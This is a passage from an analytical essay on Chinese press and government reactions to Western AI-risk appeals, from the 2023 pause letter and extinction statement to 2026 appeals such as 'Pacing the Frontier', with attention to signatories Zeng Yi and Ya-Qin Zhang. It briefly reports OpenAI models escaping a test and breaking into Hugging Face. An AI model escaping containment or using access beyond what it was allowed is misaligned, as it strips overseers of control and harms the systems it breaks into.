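Zeng's short-term route to disaster starts from the same idea Shen had used for reassurance, that ChatGPT does not truly understand anything. But a mistake by such a system can kill large numbers of people only if somebody has connected it to something capable of killing them, and weapons are the only example Zeng gives. He also does not explain how such an accident would end the human species rather than cause a terrible but limited catastrophe. His scenario is a good argument for keeping unreliable systems away from dangerous equipment, but a weaker one for using the word "extinction".

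Zeng also never mentions in this text that he had signed either document. He attributes them to "international scholars and industry experts" and says that perhaps only a minority had signed so far, but that a minority who step forward first can eventually bring the majority with them. No other Chinese signatory came as close to describing the signatories as dissenters.

No Chinese-language version of the article has turned up, in the Global Times' Chinese sister paper or anywhere else. Wenhui Bao reported in Chinese that Zeng supported a pause. But no known Chinese-language item from the following weeks mentioned that he had also signed a warning about extinction, apart from an English list of names at the foot of a blog post.

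### Zhang, Zhan and what happened to the signatories

TechNode's paragraph is the only known Chinese report that named Ya-Qin Zhang or Zhan, a colleague at his institute, at the time. No interview has been found in which either explains why they signed the statement, which compared the dangers of AI to nuclear war. Zhang should have been the easiest signatory for the Chinese press to write about, because he was a former president of Baidu, the search company whose executives were urging others to move fast on AI.

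Zhang did later discuss extreme risks in Chinese. In a 2024 text on the website of his institute, Tsinghua AIR, he wrote that large models might bring a risk to human survival comparable (相当) to nuclear weapons and pandemics, which is stronger than the statement's "alongside". He recommended compulsory registration for AI systems above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. He also wanted "red lines" that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, and 10% of investment in the most advanced models to go to risk research. He was also optimistic about the industry, forecasting in the same text that the AI era would bring at least a hundred times the industrial opportunities of the personal computer era.

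Zhang did not mention the extinction statement there, although he described two later joint statements, from meetings in Britain in October 2023 and Beijing in March 2024. He probably did not omit it out of embarrassment, since he was publicising other warnings that Chinese and foreign scientists had signed together. He had helped to found those meetings, but was one of hundreds who signed the American statement. His institute has since publicised that founding role. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists him as a founder of the series, alongside Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua.

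Zeng's career did not visibly suffer either. China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024), an English report of a seminar in Beijing, introduced him as a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI and quoted him as saying that work on AI safety was not a contest for international influence, but did not mention his signatures. By April 2025 he was founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and still on the board of the national governance committee, according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore. In the spring of 2026, Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026) reported that he had appeared with its dean, Xue Lan, at a meeting in the United States Capitol on existential risk.

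This makes it hard to see Zeng or Zhang as dissidents whom the authorities merely tolerated, but it does not show that signing helped them. Both already held senior posts, and a less prominent academic might have faced different consequences. No article found so far in a mainland outlet mentions that Cai, Zhang Yizhe or the other lesser-known signatories signed.

People in China could hear their scientists warn about AI without learning that some of them had signed either international appeal, because news of the signatures spread mostly in English. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in an online newsletter, rejects the suspicion that Chinese scientists express concern mainly to impress foreigners. Most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, on local platforms, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Zhang's 2024 text and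 Zeng's interview in Shanghai both fit that description.

### How a few names became "China"

Reporters abroad gave the signatures more importance as they retold the story. The headline in Hong Kong was about "several Chinese AI experts", which Communications Today shortened to "Chinese experts". On 5 April, Das (2023) wrote in *Halting AI*, an article for the Indian news site Firstpost, that "Musk and China" shared an ulterior motive for wanting a pause. Das relied on SCMP's interviews and reworded some of the quotations while keeping the quotation marks.

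Das argued that American export controls had cut China off from the best chips, that its companies could not match GPT-4, and that China therefore stood to gain if everyone stopped. The incentive was real enough, but one would expect it to make those companies welcome a pause, and the executives best placed to benefit, Zhou Hongyi of 360 and Du Lan of iFlytek, had opposed it a few days earlier. The supporters Das cited were mostly academics and founders of small companies, and the article contains no evidence that any of them was acting for the state or a large developer.

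Reports on the extinction statement did the same, though more mildly. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that leading AI scientists "in the U.S. and China" had signed. This was accurate, but only three or four of the more than 350 signatories were from the mainland, too few to show what Chinese scientists in general believed. CLAI and CAIEG, the two centres led by Zeng, wrote only that "some Chinese professionals" had signed the pause letter, and their survey found opinion divided.

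The most developed example is a memo that MIRI issued in April 2026 and revised in July. MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and a common objection is that China would never agree. The memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, lists a dozen items in response, including speeches by Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang and documents from the Foreign Ministry. One item is that Zeng signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. Zeng appears in four of the twelve items, more than Xi.

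MIRI says that the memo combines government statements with those of "prominent figures", so it does not misdescribe Zeng. There is also a reasonable case for including him. He works at a state academy, sits on a national committee and is one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute. The Global Times gave him space to defend the appeals. A Chinese scholar with those roles would be unlikely to campaign for years for something the leadership had forbidden, so his signatures show that the position was permissible.

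But allowing an opinion to be published does not make it government policy. China Daily published Zhou's objections as readily as the Global Times published Zeng's defence, so by the same reasoning Zhou's view that it was "too early to worry" would also be a signal from China. The memo includes nobody who opposed a pause. It also begins with a speech Xi gave in July 2026 and discusses Zeng's 2023 signatures much later, so a hurried reader could easily take the speech and the signatures as parts of one settled national position.

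Carnegie Endowment researchers interpreted the same signatures differently. They wrote that concern about extreme risks began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and that joining international statements was one way "policy entrepreneurs" built a case inside China. On that reading, the signatories were trying to influence the government rather than speaking for it. This fits better with what was published in 2023. Shen asked Zeng to explain a personal decision, and he answered in the first person. In June he wrote of a minority that hoped to persuade others.

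Zeng briefed the United Nations Security Council as an expert on 18 July 2023 and repeated that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave the country's position separately. Only Zhang had the authority to speak for the country, but MIRI quotes both of them as signals from China.

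## Whether the coverage came before or after leaders spoke about AI risk

Whether Chinese media covered the two texts before or after China's leaders spoke about AI risk depends on which of the leaders' statements one counts. Xi Jinping called for "controllable" AI in 2018, more than four years before the pause letter. On 28 April 2023, a month after the letter, the Politburo (about two dozen senior Party leaders) mentioned risks in a sentence about artificial general intelligence. In October 2023, months after the main coverage of both texts, Xi introduced a document that asked developers to keep AI under human control.

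A statement counts as a leadership signal only if it is public, comes from Xi or a top Party body, and mentions the risks of AI. Statements by ministries and regulators don't qualify, because each speaks for its own department and can emphasize different things. For example, in September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Around the same time, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson warned that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*).

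### What the leaders said

Xi called for controllable AI at least as early as 31 October 2018, at a Politburo study session, a meeting at which an outside expert lectures the leaders. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives an English version of the readout, the official summary that Xinhua released. Xi wanted officials to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks" and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". Both requests are in one sentence near the end. Most of the speech is about national competition, basic research and the use of AI in industry, hospitals and policing.

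Xi also wanted China's core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". This supports Sheehan's judgement that "controllable" referred mainly to China's control over the technology, and only loosely, if at all, to people's control over machines. DigiChina's editors added that official media reported the session in much less detail in English, so foreign readers could easily have missed the sentence about risk.

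Two later Party documents also preceded the pause letter. On 7 December 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued an outline that was its first policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (Sheehan, 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*). On 20 March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology that singled out AI, medicine and the life sciences. Both documents show that the leadership was worried about harm from AI, but mostly the kinds of harm that come from an uncontrolled internet or careless laboratory work.

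The Politburo met on 28 April 2023 to discuss the economy. Xinhua's English readout, *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), has one sentence on AI, directly after a passage on electric cars. The leaders called for "attaching importance to artificial general intelligence", fostering an environment friendly to innovation, and working to "ward off risks", which they did not specify. Elsewhere in the readout, "risks" refers to the economy in general and to "key areas", just before passages on housing and local government debt. The risks in the AI sentence could be machines that escape control, but they could equally be banned content, lost jobs or the bubble in AI shares that the Economic Daily had warned about 18 days earlier.

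Observers disagreed about which part of the sentence was new. South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported that the leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about artificial general intelligence. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, treated the interest in general AI itself as new, since earlier plans had rarely mentioned it. Heide's emphasis fits the text better, because two of the sentence's three parts encourage development and Xi had already spoken of preventing AI's risks in 2018.

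On 30 May 2023 the Party's National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, held the meeting that Yao cited. Yao's trade-press article of 7 June is second-hand evidence of what the commission said, unlike the official readouts of the two Politburo meetings, so the date is more reliable than any particular wording. A body responsible for national security would naturally use *anquan* to mean "security", so a mention of AI there may be unrelated to the signatories' fears.

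Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. His speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), has two sentences on AI, under the fifth of eight planned steps. In them, he promised to put forward the initiative and to promote "sound, orderly and secure AI development", but he did not mention human control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a summary the same day, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In it, the ministry describes AI's risks as hard to predict and asks for "controllable" technology, but also does not mention human control.

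The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that organisations developing AI should make it easier to explain and predict, improve their data, and ensure that "AI always remains under human control". The ministry's page is dated 20 October, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules around the world, records that the internet regulator published the initiative on 18 October.

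Sheehan regards the phrase as a principle that the top leadership had now endorsed. That is fair, since Xi introduced the document personally. But human control was a small part of the long list of principles he endorsed, and neither the speech nor the ministry's summary mentioned it.

### Documents from a ministry and a regulator

On 25 September 2021, an expert committee connected with the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This is the earliest known Chinese policy text to raise a concern similar to the pause letter's. Sheehan calls the norms soft law from a single ministry that did not necessarily represent the leaders' views, so they do not count as leaders speaking about AI risk.

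China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 13 days after the pause letter, but they were not a reply to it. The rules dealt with what chatbots tell the public. Companies would have to ensure that training data and answers were "true and accurate" and that content embodied "Core Socialist Values", and they would have to register their algorithms with the regulator. None of these requirements would have prevented a company from training a system that nobody knew how to control.

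### The dates in order

The table lists leaders' statements on AI risk alongside the main coverage, and marks ministry and regulator documents separately. Coverage is dated by when it appeared in China.

| Date | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Xi calls for "secure, reliable, and controllable" AI | Leadership signal |
| 7 December 2020 | Central Committee calls for measures on algorithms and deepfakes | Leadership signal, narrow |
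| 25 September 2021 | Expert committee's norms call for human control of AI | Ministry document |
| 20 March 2022 | Central Committee and State Council opinions single out AI ethics | Leadership signal, general |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Outside event |
| 29 March 2023 | Founder Park, FishC and CGTN cover the pause letter | Coverage |
| 30 March 2023 | China Daily and the Global Times report Zhou Hongyi's objections | Coverage |
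| 3 April 2023 | China Daily prints a column in favour of a pause | Coverage |
| 11 April 2023 | Draft rules on generative AI | Regulator document |
| 13 April 2023 | Gong's column in Science and Technology Daily | Coverage |
| 28 April 2023 | Politburo mentions artificial general intelligence and risks | Leadership signal |
| 12 May 2023 | Wenhui Bao interviews Zeng Yi | Coverage |
| 30 May 2023 | National Security Commission meets, according to Yao | Leadership signal, second-hand |
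| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement | Outside event |
| 31 May 2023 | TechNode reports the extinction statement | Coverage |
| 3 June 2023 | Fortune China reports it in Chinese | Coverage |
| 4 June 2023 | Global Times publishes Zeng's article | Coverage |
| July 2023 | Final rules on generative AI | Regulator document |
| 18 October 2023 | Xi introduces the Global AI Governance Initiative | Leadership signal |

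If Xi's 2018 speech is the starting point, all the coverage came after leaders had spoken, but so did every other Chinese article about AI since that autumn, including articles about face recognition and delivery apps. Xi's general call therefore cannot explain why newspapers wrote about a proposed pause in AI training in the last days of March 2023.

The first reports on the pause letter appeared 30 days before the Politburo meeting of April 2023, the China Daily column 25 days before and Gong's column 15 days before. The Wenhui Bao interview came two weeks after the meeting, and the first coverage of the extinction statement more than a month after. Examples around this date can therefore be used to argue either that the press led or that it followed.

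All the coverage appeared four to seven months before the October 2023 initiative, but whether it came before leaders spoke about AI risk depends on what kind of statement counts. General calls for controllable technology are easy to find early on, while statements about people losing control of AI are harder to find and came later. If the statement must also treat AI safety as a public danger in its own right, the date is later still. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Sheehan notes that the clause is in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety and biological threats, which suggests that it refers to large-scale danger to the public and not merely forbidden content.

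Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, two years after the coverage of the pause letter, at the first Politburo study session on AI since 2018. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Xi emphasised Chinese superiority in AI and better domestic chips but also asked for new laws and monitoring of AI's risks. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) quotes his warning that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

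### The coincidence of 30 May

The National Security Commission met on the day the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement. Yao based an article partly on the shared date, but the timing is not evidence that either event influenced the other.

Neither side had time to react to the other. The center had the text and confirmed signatories ready before it published. A Party commission does not assemble the country's top leaders at a few hours' notice to discuss a one-sentence statement from an American non-profit. The time difference makes a reaction even less likely, because it was already three in the afternoon in Beijing when 30 May began in San Francisco, where the center is based.

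Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan had agreed to sign before the 30th, so at least three people in Beijing knew that a statement was coming, and one of them could have told an official. There is no evidence that any of them did, and an official who had heard about it would have had little reason to change the agenda of a national security meeting. The center had no obvious way to learn the date of a closed Party meeting, and no obvious reason to want to know it.

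The shared date makes later coverage harder to interpret. A Chinese editor who wrote about AI dangers in the first week of June might have had the scientists, the commission, or both in mind. Unless the article mentions one of them, its date doesn't show which.

### Whether the press waited for permission

Three explanations could account for the order of events. The press may have waited for the leaders' permission to discuss AI risk. The press and the leaders may both have reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Or scientists and journalists may have helped prompt the leaders to speak about it. Each explanation predicts different timing and content for the coverage.

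The coverage around April 2023 suggests that Chinese newspapers were not waiting for leaders' permission to discuss AI risk. State outlets printed arguments for and against a pause in the two weeks after the letter appeared, before the Politburo had mentioned the subject. There is less known coverage of the extinction statement, which came after the Politburo had spoken, than of the pause letter. If newspapers had needed permission, they would presumably have published more once the Politburo spoke, perhaps repeating its wording.

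This explanation may work better for coverage aimed at domestic readers, since permission probably matters more for what they see. Most of the early state coverage was in English, for foreigners, and the fullest Chinese-language case for a pause appeared on 12 May, after the Politburo meeting. But China Youth Daily had apparently reported the letter in Chinese within days of its release, and the China Daily column seems to have come from the Beijing News, whose readers are in the capital. Shen Qiusha of Wenhui Bao also had an obvious reason to return to the letter in May, because Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google.

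Xi's 2018 speech might have given the press standing permission for any discussion of AI risk. This explanation is harder to refute, but only because it predicts so little. If the press already had permission, it was not waiting for it in 2023.

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that Chinese writers did not need a new signal from leaders but argued in language the Party already approved of. Zhou Hongyi's statement that the greatest risk to security is a lack of development is almost the same as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which Sheehan describes as a long-standing Party phrase that scholars and policy advisers often quote. Du Lan's "safe, controllable" AI likewise resembled Xi's formula. Both executives could therefore sound official while opposing a pause, but a supporter of a pause could quote the same formula.

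Unpublished instructions could have shaped the coverage, and comparing public dates would not reveal them. An editor might also have decided independently never to propose a halt at a named Chinese laboratory. The known coverage contains no such proposals. This could reflect caution, but it could also reflect the fact that Chinese companies had not yet reached the level at which training would have stopped under the letter's proposal.

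### Whether both reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4

The events of spring 2023 fit the idea that ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted both the press and China's leaders to discuss AI. If they did, official interest should have grown before the pause letter as well as after it, leaders should have talked about falling behind as much as about danger, and either the press or the leaders could have spoken first.

Officials were discussing ChatGPT weeks before the pause letter, as the science minister's remarks of 24 February show. The regulator's draft rules had an even earlier origin. According to Sheehan, the regulator completed rules on synthetic content on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, but soon judged them inadequate for chatbots. The new draft covered almost the same ground, with more on text and training data. Sheehan identifies the "spark" for it as the leap in large language models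 and the public interest that followed. The pause letter is unlikely to have caused the draft, which appeared less than two weeks later and took its main provisions from the earlier rules.

The Politburo's sentence fits a concern for economic growth just as well. Singer and Sheehan describe ChatGPT as a shock that showed Chinese developers had fallen behind American ones, at a bad time. China's economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, and in October of that year the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train large models. Leaders in that position would want general AI for growth and add a few words about risk, which is roughly what the Politburo did.

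The 30-day gap between the letter and the meeting also matters less because the meeting was a regular one. The South China Morning Post calls the April session the Politburo's quarterly meeting on social and economic development. Leaders would therefore have discussed the economy that month with or without the letter, and ChatGPT was by then an economic subject. Almost any AI news from March would have come shortly before the meeting's readout.

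ChatGPT's release can explain why leaders returned to AI in 2023, but it explains their language about control less well, because that language was older. Xi asked for controllable AI four years before ChatGPT, and the expert committee asked for human control 14 months before it. A common cause also doesn't rule out influence. ChatGPT may have made leaders willing to listen to scientists, who may then have influenced them.

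### Whether scientists and journalists moved the leaders

Experts can plausibly change policy in China because Xi does not decide everything. Sheehan's 2023 paper describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a real-world event creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine how officials understand it and which solutions are unacceptable. Next, scholars, companies and journalists debate solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, ministries and Party bodies compete to turn some of those solutions into rules. An idea may pass back and forth between the layers several times.

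In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the direction for AI policy but had not directed the rules themselves by mid-2023. State media did not describe him as doing so, and the rules lacked the uncompromising approach typical of his interventions elsewhere. Sheehan could often trace individual provisions to think tanks or academics. Officials had fewer fixed interests to defend than in older fields, which left unusual room for public argument. Sheehan's later analysis adds that senior Chinese scientists often have a stronger voice in policy debates than their American counterparts because they sit on government advisory bodies. Chinese company heads are less willing or able to lead such debates in public.

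There are two good examples of this influence. Regulators included protections for delivery workers in the rules on recommendation algorithms after academics and journalists had documented how scheduling software endangered these workers. In 2023, scholars held meetings and published articles criticising the draft rules on generative AI, while companies, especially Baidu, lobbied in private. Singer and Sheehan show that the final version in July reflected many of the scholars' suggestions.

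The case of the delivery workers shows signs of press influence. Reporters described harm to identifiable people in China, the public was angry, and the final rules contained a provision that matched the complaint. By contrast, coverage of the pause letter and the extinction statement described mostly future dangers, the surviving pages show little public reaction, and no leadership signal from 2023 contains anything like a pause or compares AI with nuclear war. Any influence journalists had on the leaders over AI risk in 2023 is therefore harder to trace.

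The July rules show that experts could change a draft within three months, but they made it less restrictive. The draft had demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in training data, a standard that Singer and Sheehan consider effectively impossible to meet. The best-documented influence of Chinese scholars that spring and summer therefore helped companies build chatbots. The same scholars could still have worried about extreme risks such as losing control of AI, but evidence that experts had influence does not show that they made the leaders more cautious.

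Stronger evidence comes from the wording on human control. The October 2023 initiative repeats the September 2021 norm almost exactly, and Sheehan treats it as an echo. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee that wrote the norms, and Zeng sits on the national governance committee, evidently the same body. Scholars therefore had a route to the leadership that didn't depend on the pause letter, the extinction statement or any newspaper. The wording had travelled at least the first part of that route before the Future of Life Institute wrote its letter.

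Gao Wen's case is more ambiguous. Gao, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured the Politburo in 2018, at the session where Xi asked for controllable AI. The readout records only that Gao explained the issue and offered suggestions, so it is unclear whether he warned the leaders of catastrophe. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that an artificial general intelligence able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility.

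*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) makes the most direct claim for the extinction statement's influence. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, it argues that senior Chinese figures' presence in international forums and publications, including the statement, "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one ranked below economic growth. It describes academics as main channels for policy ideas, with Tsinghua at the centre.

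Their argument is about a process that ended in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, made its debut in Paris. That process included the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, after Xi had introduced the initiative. The signatures may well have helped the people who built the association without affecting what the leaders said in 2023. And in their argument, the credit goes to the scientists who took part, not to Chinese newspapers, most of which are not known to have reported that those scientists had signed. An adviser could simply mention the statement in a meeting.

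The initiative may also have had a diplomatic purpose. Britain had invited China to Bletchley Park, and Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making. Much of the initiative reflects that fear. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, objects to technological monopolies and coercive measures in the supply chain, and calls for a larger role for developing countries. A government that wanted a place in the coming negotiations had reason to include a phrase about human control that foreign scientists would welcome. The text doesn't show whether the motive was real concern, diplomacy or both. Sheehan acknowledged that China's decision to sign the summit's declaration might likewise have reflected real concern or geopolitical manoeuvring.

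The order of events cannot show whether the coverage influenced leaders. All of it preceded the October initiative, but so did the American chip restrictions, the Bletchley invitation, the July rules and a full-day forum on the safety of advanced AI that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held in June. Any of these could have mattered more than a newspaper column. A leader who spoke after an article appeared may also have reached the same view before it, since officials may discuss an idea for months before it appears in a readout.

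The order of events can only rule out possible causes. The China Daily column appeared before the Politburo's sentence, so the sentence did not prompt it, and the two 2023 texts could not have produced wording the committee used in 2021. Showing that a signatory or a journalist influenced the leaders would require other evidence, such as a draft with an expert's changes, an official's account of a briefing, or a distinctive phrase from one of the texts in a later Party document. No such evidence has turned up for the coverage of either text.

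## How Chinese media covered later appeals to slow AI

Coverage of several later appeals offers a rough test of whether statements by China's leaders widened what the press could say about AI risk. If they did, state media should have covered these appeals more than they covered the pause letter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic argued that the world needed a way to pause work on the most advanced models. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement addressed to the United States government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay that the industry must slow down.

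### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The signatories wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. They included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Yao has won the Turing Award, which no mainland signatory in 2023 had done, so an editor in Beijing could now name a Chinese winner alongside Hinton and Bengio, the two "godfathers" of AI.

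Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, published an English report, *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), at 18:24 on 22 October. Its first sentence names Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and the American political strategist Steve Bannon rather than Yao, and its photograph shows Bengio. Too little mainland coverage of the statement is known to tell whether editors there promoted Yao's name or left it out.

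In May 2026 Tsinghua AIR was still willing to publicize the signing of an international warning about AI. It reported on its website that Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Bengio and Russell had met other scientists in London in April, where the participants drew up and signed a joint statement. They warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. But the statement was about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, which any government can condemn without restraining its own companies.

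### "Pacing the Frontier" in Chinese

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of that development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

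The earliest known Chinese report on the statement, Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), went online at 04:47 Beijing time on 29 July. The portal ifeng published two reports shortly after eight. *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026) was based on Bloomberg, and *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026) was based on Business Insider. At 08:27, Yicai, a business news organisation controlled by the state-owned Shanghai Media Group, published a one-paragraph report by Lü (2026), *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制*.

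The longest news report was *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (2026), from The Paper, a state-owned site in Shanghai. It survives in a repost that the science site ScienceNet published at 16:20 that day. A week later Fortune China published *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏*, a translation of an American article, Nolan (2026).

| Outlet | Kind | Demand or message in the headline | Signatories named |
|---|---|---|---|
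| Huxiu | Commercial, from a WeChat account | "A warning to all humanity" | OpenAI and Anthropic leaders first |
| ifeng, finance | Portal | Slow AI down | None |
| ifeng, technology | Portal | Control AI development | Amodei first |
| Yicai (Lü) | State-owned | International cooperation on an AI "brake" | None |
| The Paper | State-owned | Regulate the pace of automated AI development | Quotes Dawn Song first |
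| Fortune China (Nolan) | Commercial, translated | Regulate the pace of AI development | Amodei first |

The state-owned outlets described the demand more accurately than some of the commercial ones. ifeng's finance headline said the employees were asking America to slow AI down, although the article itself described a mechanism to be used when necessary. Huxiu's article used a subheading about wanting to "press the pause button". By contrast, The Paper's reporter, 张静 (Zhang Jing), explained that the signatories had not explicitly asked for a slowdown or a pause and only wanted the option to be available.

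The Paper also covered the statement's supporters at length and included no critics. Zhang Jing quoted three signatories, then described proposals by Amodei and Demis Hassabis for bodies that would check advanced models before release. The original headline begins with "models out of control" (模型失控), using the term for loss of control that was hard to find in state media headlines in 2023. Here the term referred to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already happened, so an editor could use it without endorsing a forecast.

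The Huxiu author, writing for the WeChat account 01Founder, was tired of general warnings. People had heard that AI was risky so often, the author wrote, that the statement was as correct and as easy to ignore as a technology company's privacy policy. The idea that human inefficiency had been slowing AI development seemed new. Researchers sleep, engineers hold meetings, and managers worry about budgets. If AI took over the research, those delays might disappear. According to the article's summary, regulation could help the biggest companies keep out competitors, but the signatories really had seen capabilities growing faster than people could check and repair them.

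None of the people named in these reports works in mainland China. The closest thing to a local angle was Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, but the outlets did not treat him as a familiar figure. The Paper left his name in Latin letters, ifeng wrote it as 赵晟佳, and Fortune China wrote it as 赵胜佳, using a different character with the same sound. The Paper also left the name of Dawn Song, a Meta vice-president and Berkeley professor, in Latin letters. Neither Yicai nor The Paper asked whether employees of Chinese companies had signed or would want to, but both reported the signatories' point that countries, as well as companies, were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

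"Pacing" was difficult to translate. Yicai called the statement "Taking Control of Frontier Technology" (掌控前沿技术), while Fortune China used 调控, a word often used for government management of the economy. Both 掌控 and 调控 suggest an authority in charge, but neither necessarily suggests slowing down.

Fortune China made a more serious mistake in describing the danger. In the English article, the risk comes from AI systems "that start to design their own successors faster than anyone can understand". In the Chinese version, AI has already begun to do this, at a speed that already exceeds human understanding and control. A reader of the translation would think the signatories were reporting something that had happened. The translator also changed the remark that signatories "don't want a pause" to say they did not want a complete halt, which leaves open that they wanted a partial one. The translation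 kept the common belief that a pause would give China an advantage and added that the West would be the side pausing.

### Suspicion of Anthropic

Anthropic's June proposal had a colder reception at Fudan, a state university in Shanghai. Researchers at its centre for AI governance published a long commentary on WeChat, followed by an English version dated 17 June, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They pointed out that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before calling for restraint. Anthropic's evidence of danger, including the claim that its own AI wrote over 80% of the company's new code, could also persuade investors that it was ahead of its rivals. The commentary describes Anthropic's position as a call for a global pause, but near the end it quotes Anthropic's milder wording, that the world should have "the option to slow or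 temporarily pause" work on frontier models.

The timing is a reason to examine Anthropic's evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong. A company that sincerely feared its product might publish the same figures as one that wanted to impress investors. The commentary's practical objections are stronger. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, and negotiating a treaty might take longer than building several generations of models. The researchers also objected that no pause could cover thousands of start-ups and open-source developers. That is less convincing, because Anthropic was proposing an agreement among well-resourced frontier laboratories, which are far fewer.

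The Fudan researchers named Bengio and Musk as signatories of the 2023 pause letter, but no one from China. They noted that Amodei had not signed it, and contrasted this with his company's new interest in a pause. They did not mention that he signed the extinction statement two months after the letter. This omission makes his concern look more recent than it was. ifeng's reporter wrote that Sam Altman had reversed his position, having once criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about what to pause, but did not mention that Altman had also signed the extinction statement.

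The reaction to Amodei's September essay was sharper and came from the government. Amodei had also urged Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that America was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times carried the ministry's remarks on 14 September with comments from three Chinese researchers. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, argued that Amodei could not seek China's cooperation on pacing AI while openly trying to widen America's lead.

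Two days later the English Global Times extended the accusation to both sides of the American debate. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that executives who wanted a slowdown and officials who opposed one were both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". The July signatories had given the same problem as the reason for an international agreement, but Ma treated it as proof of bad faith. Qi quoted nobody who thought the dangers might be real. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), on the English-language site ChinaTechNews, also reported that people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect America's lead.

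Xiang had identified a real tension in Amodei's essay, which combined a slowdown with measures to hold China back. Yicai and The Paper covered "Pacing the Frontier" neutrally, and as they reported it, it contained no such measures. This difference in content may explain the difference in tone better than any change in the rules between July and September. However, Yicai and The Paper were also writing in Chinese for domestic readers, while Qi was writing in English, a week before Xi was due to meet President Trump.

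### Four Western essays in Chinese

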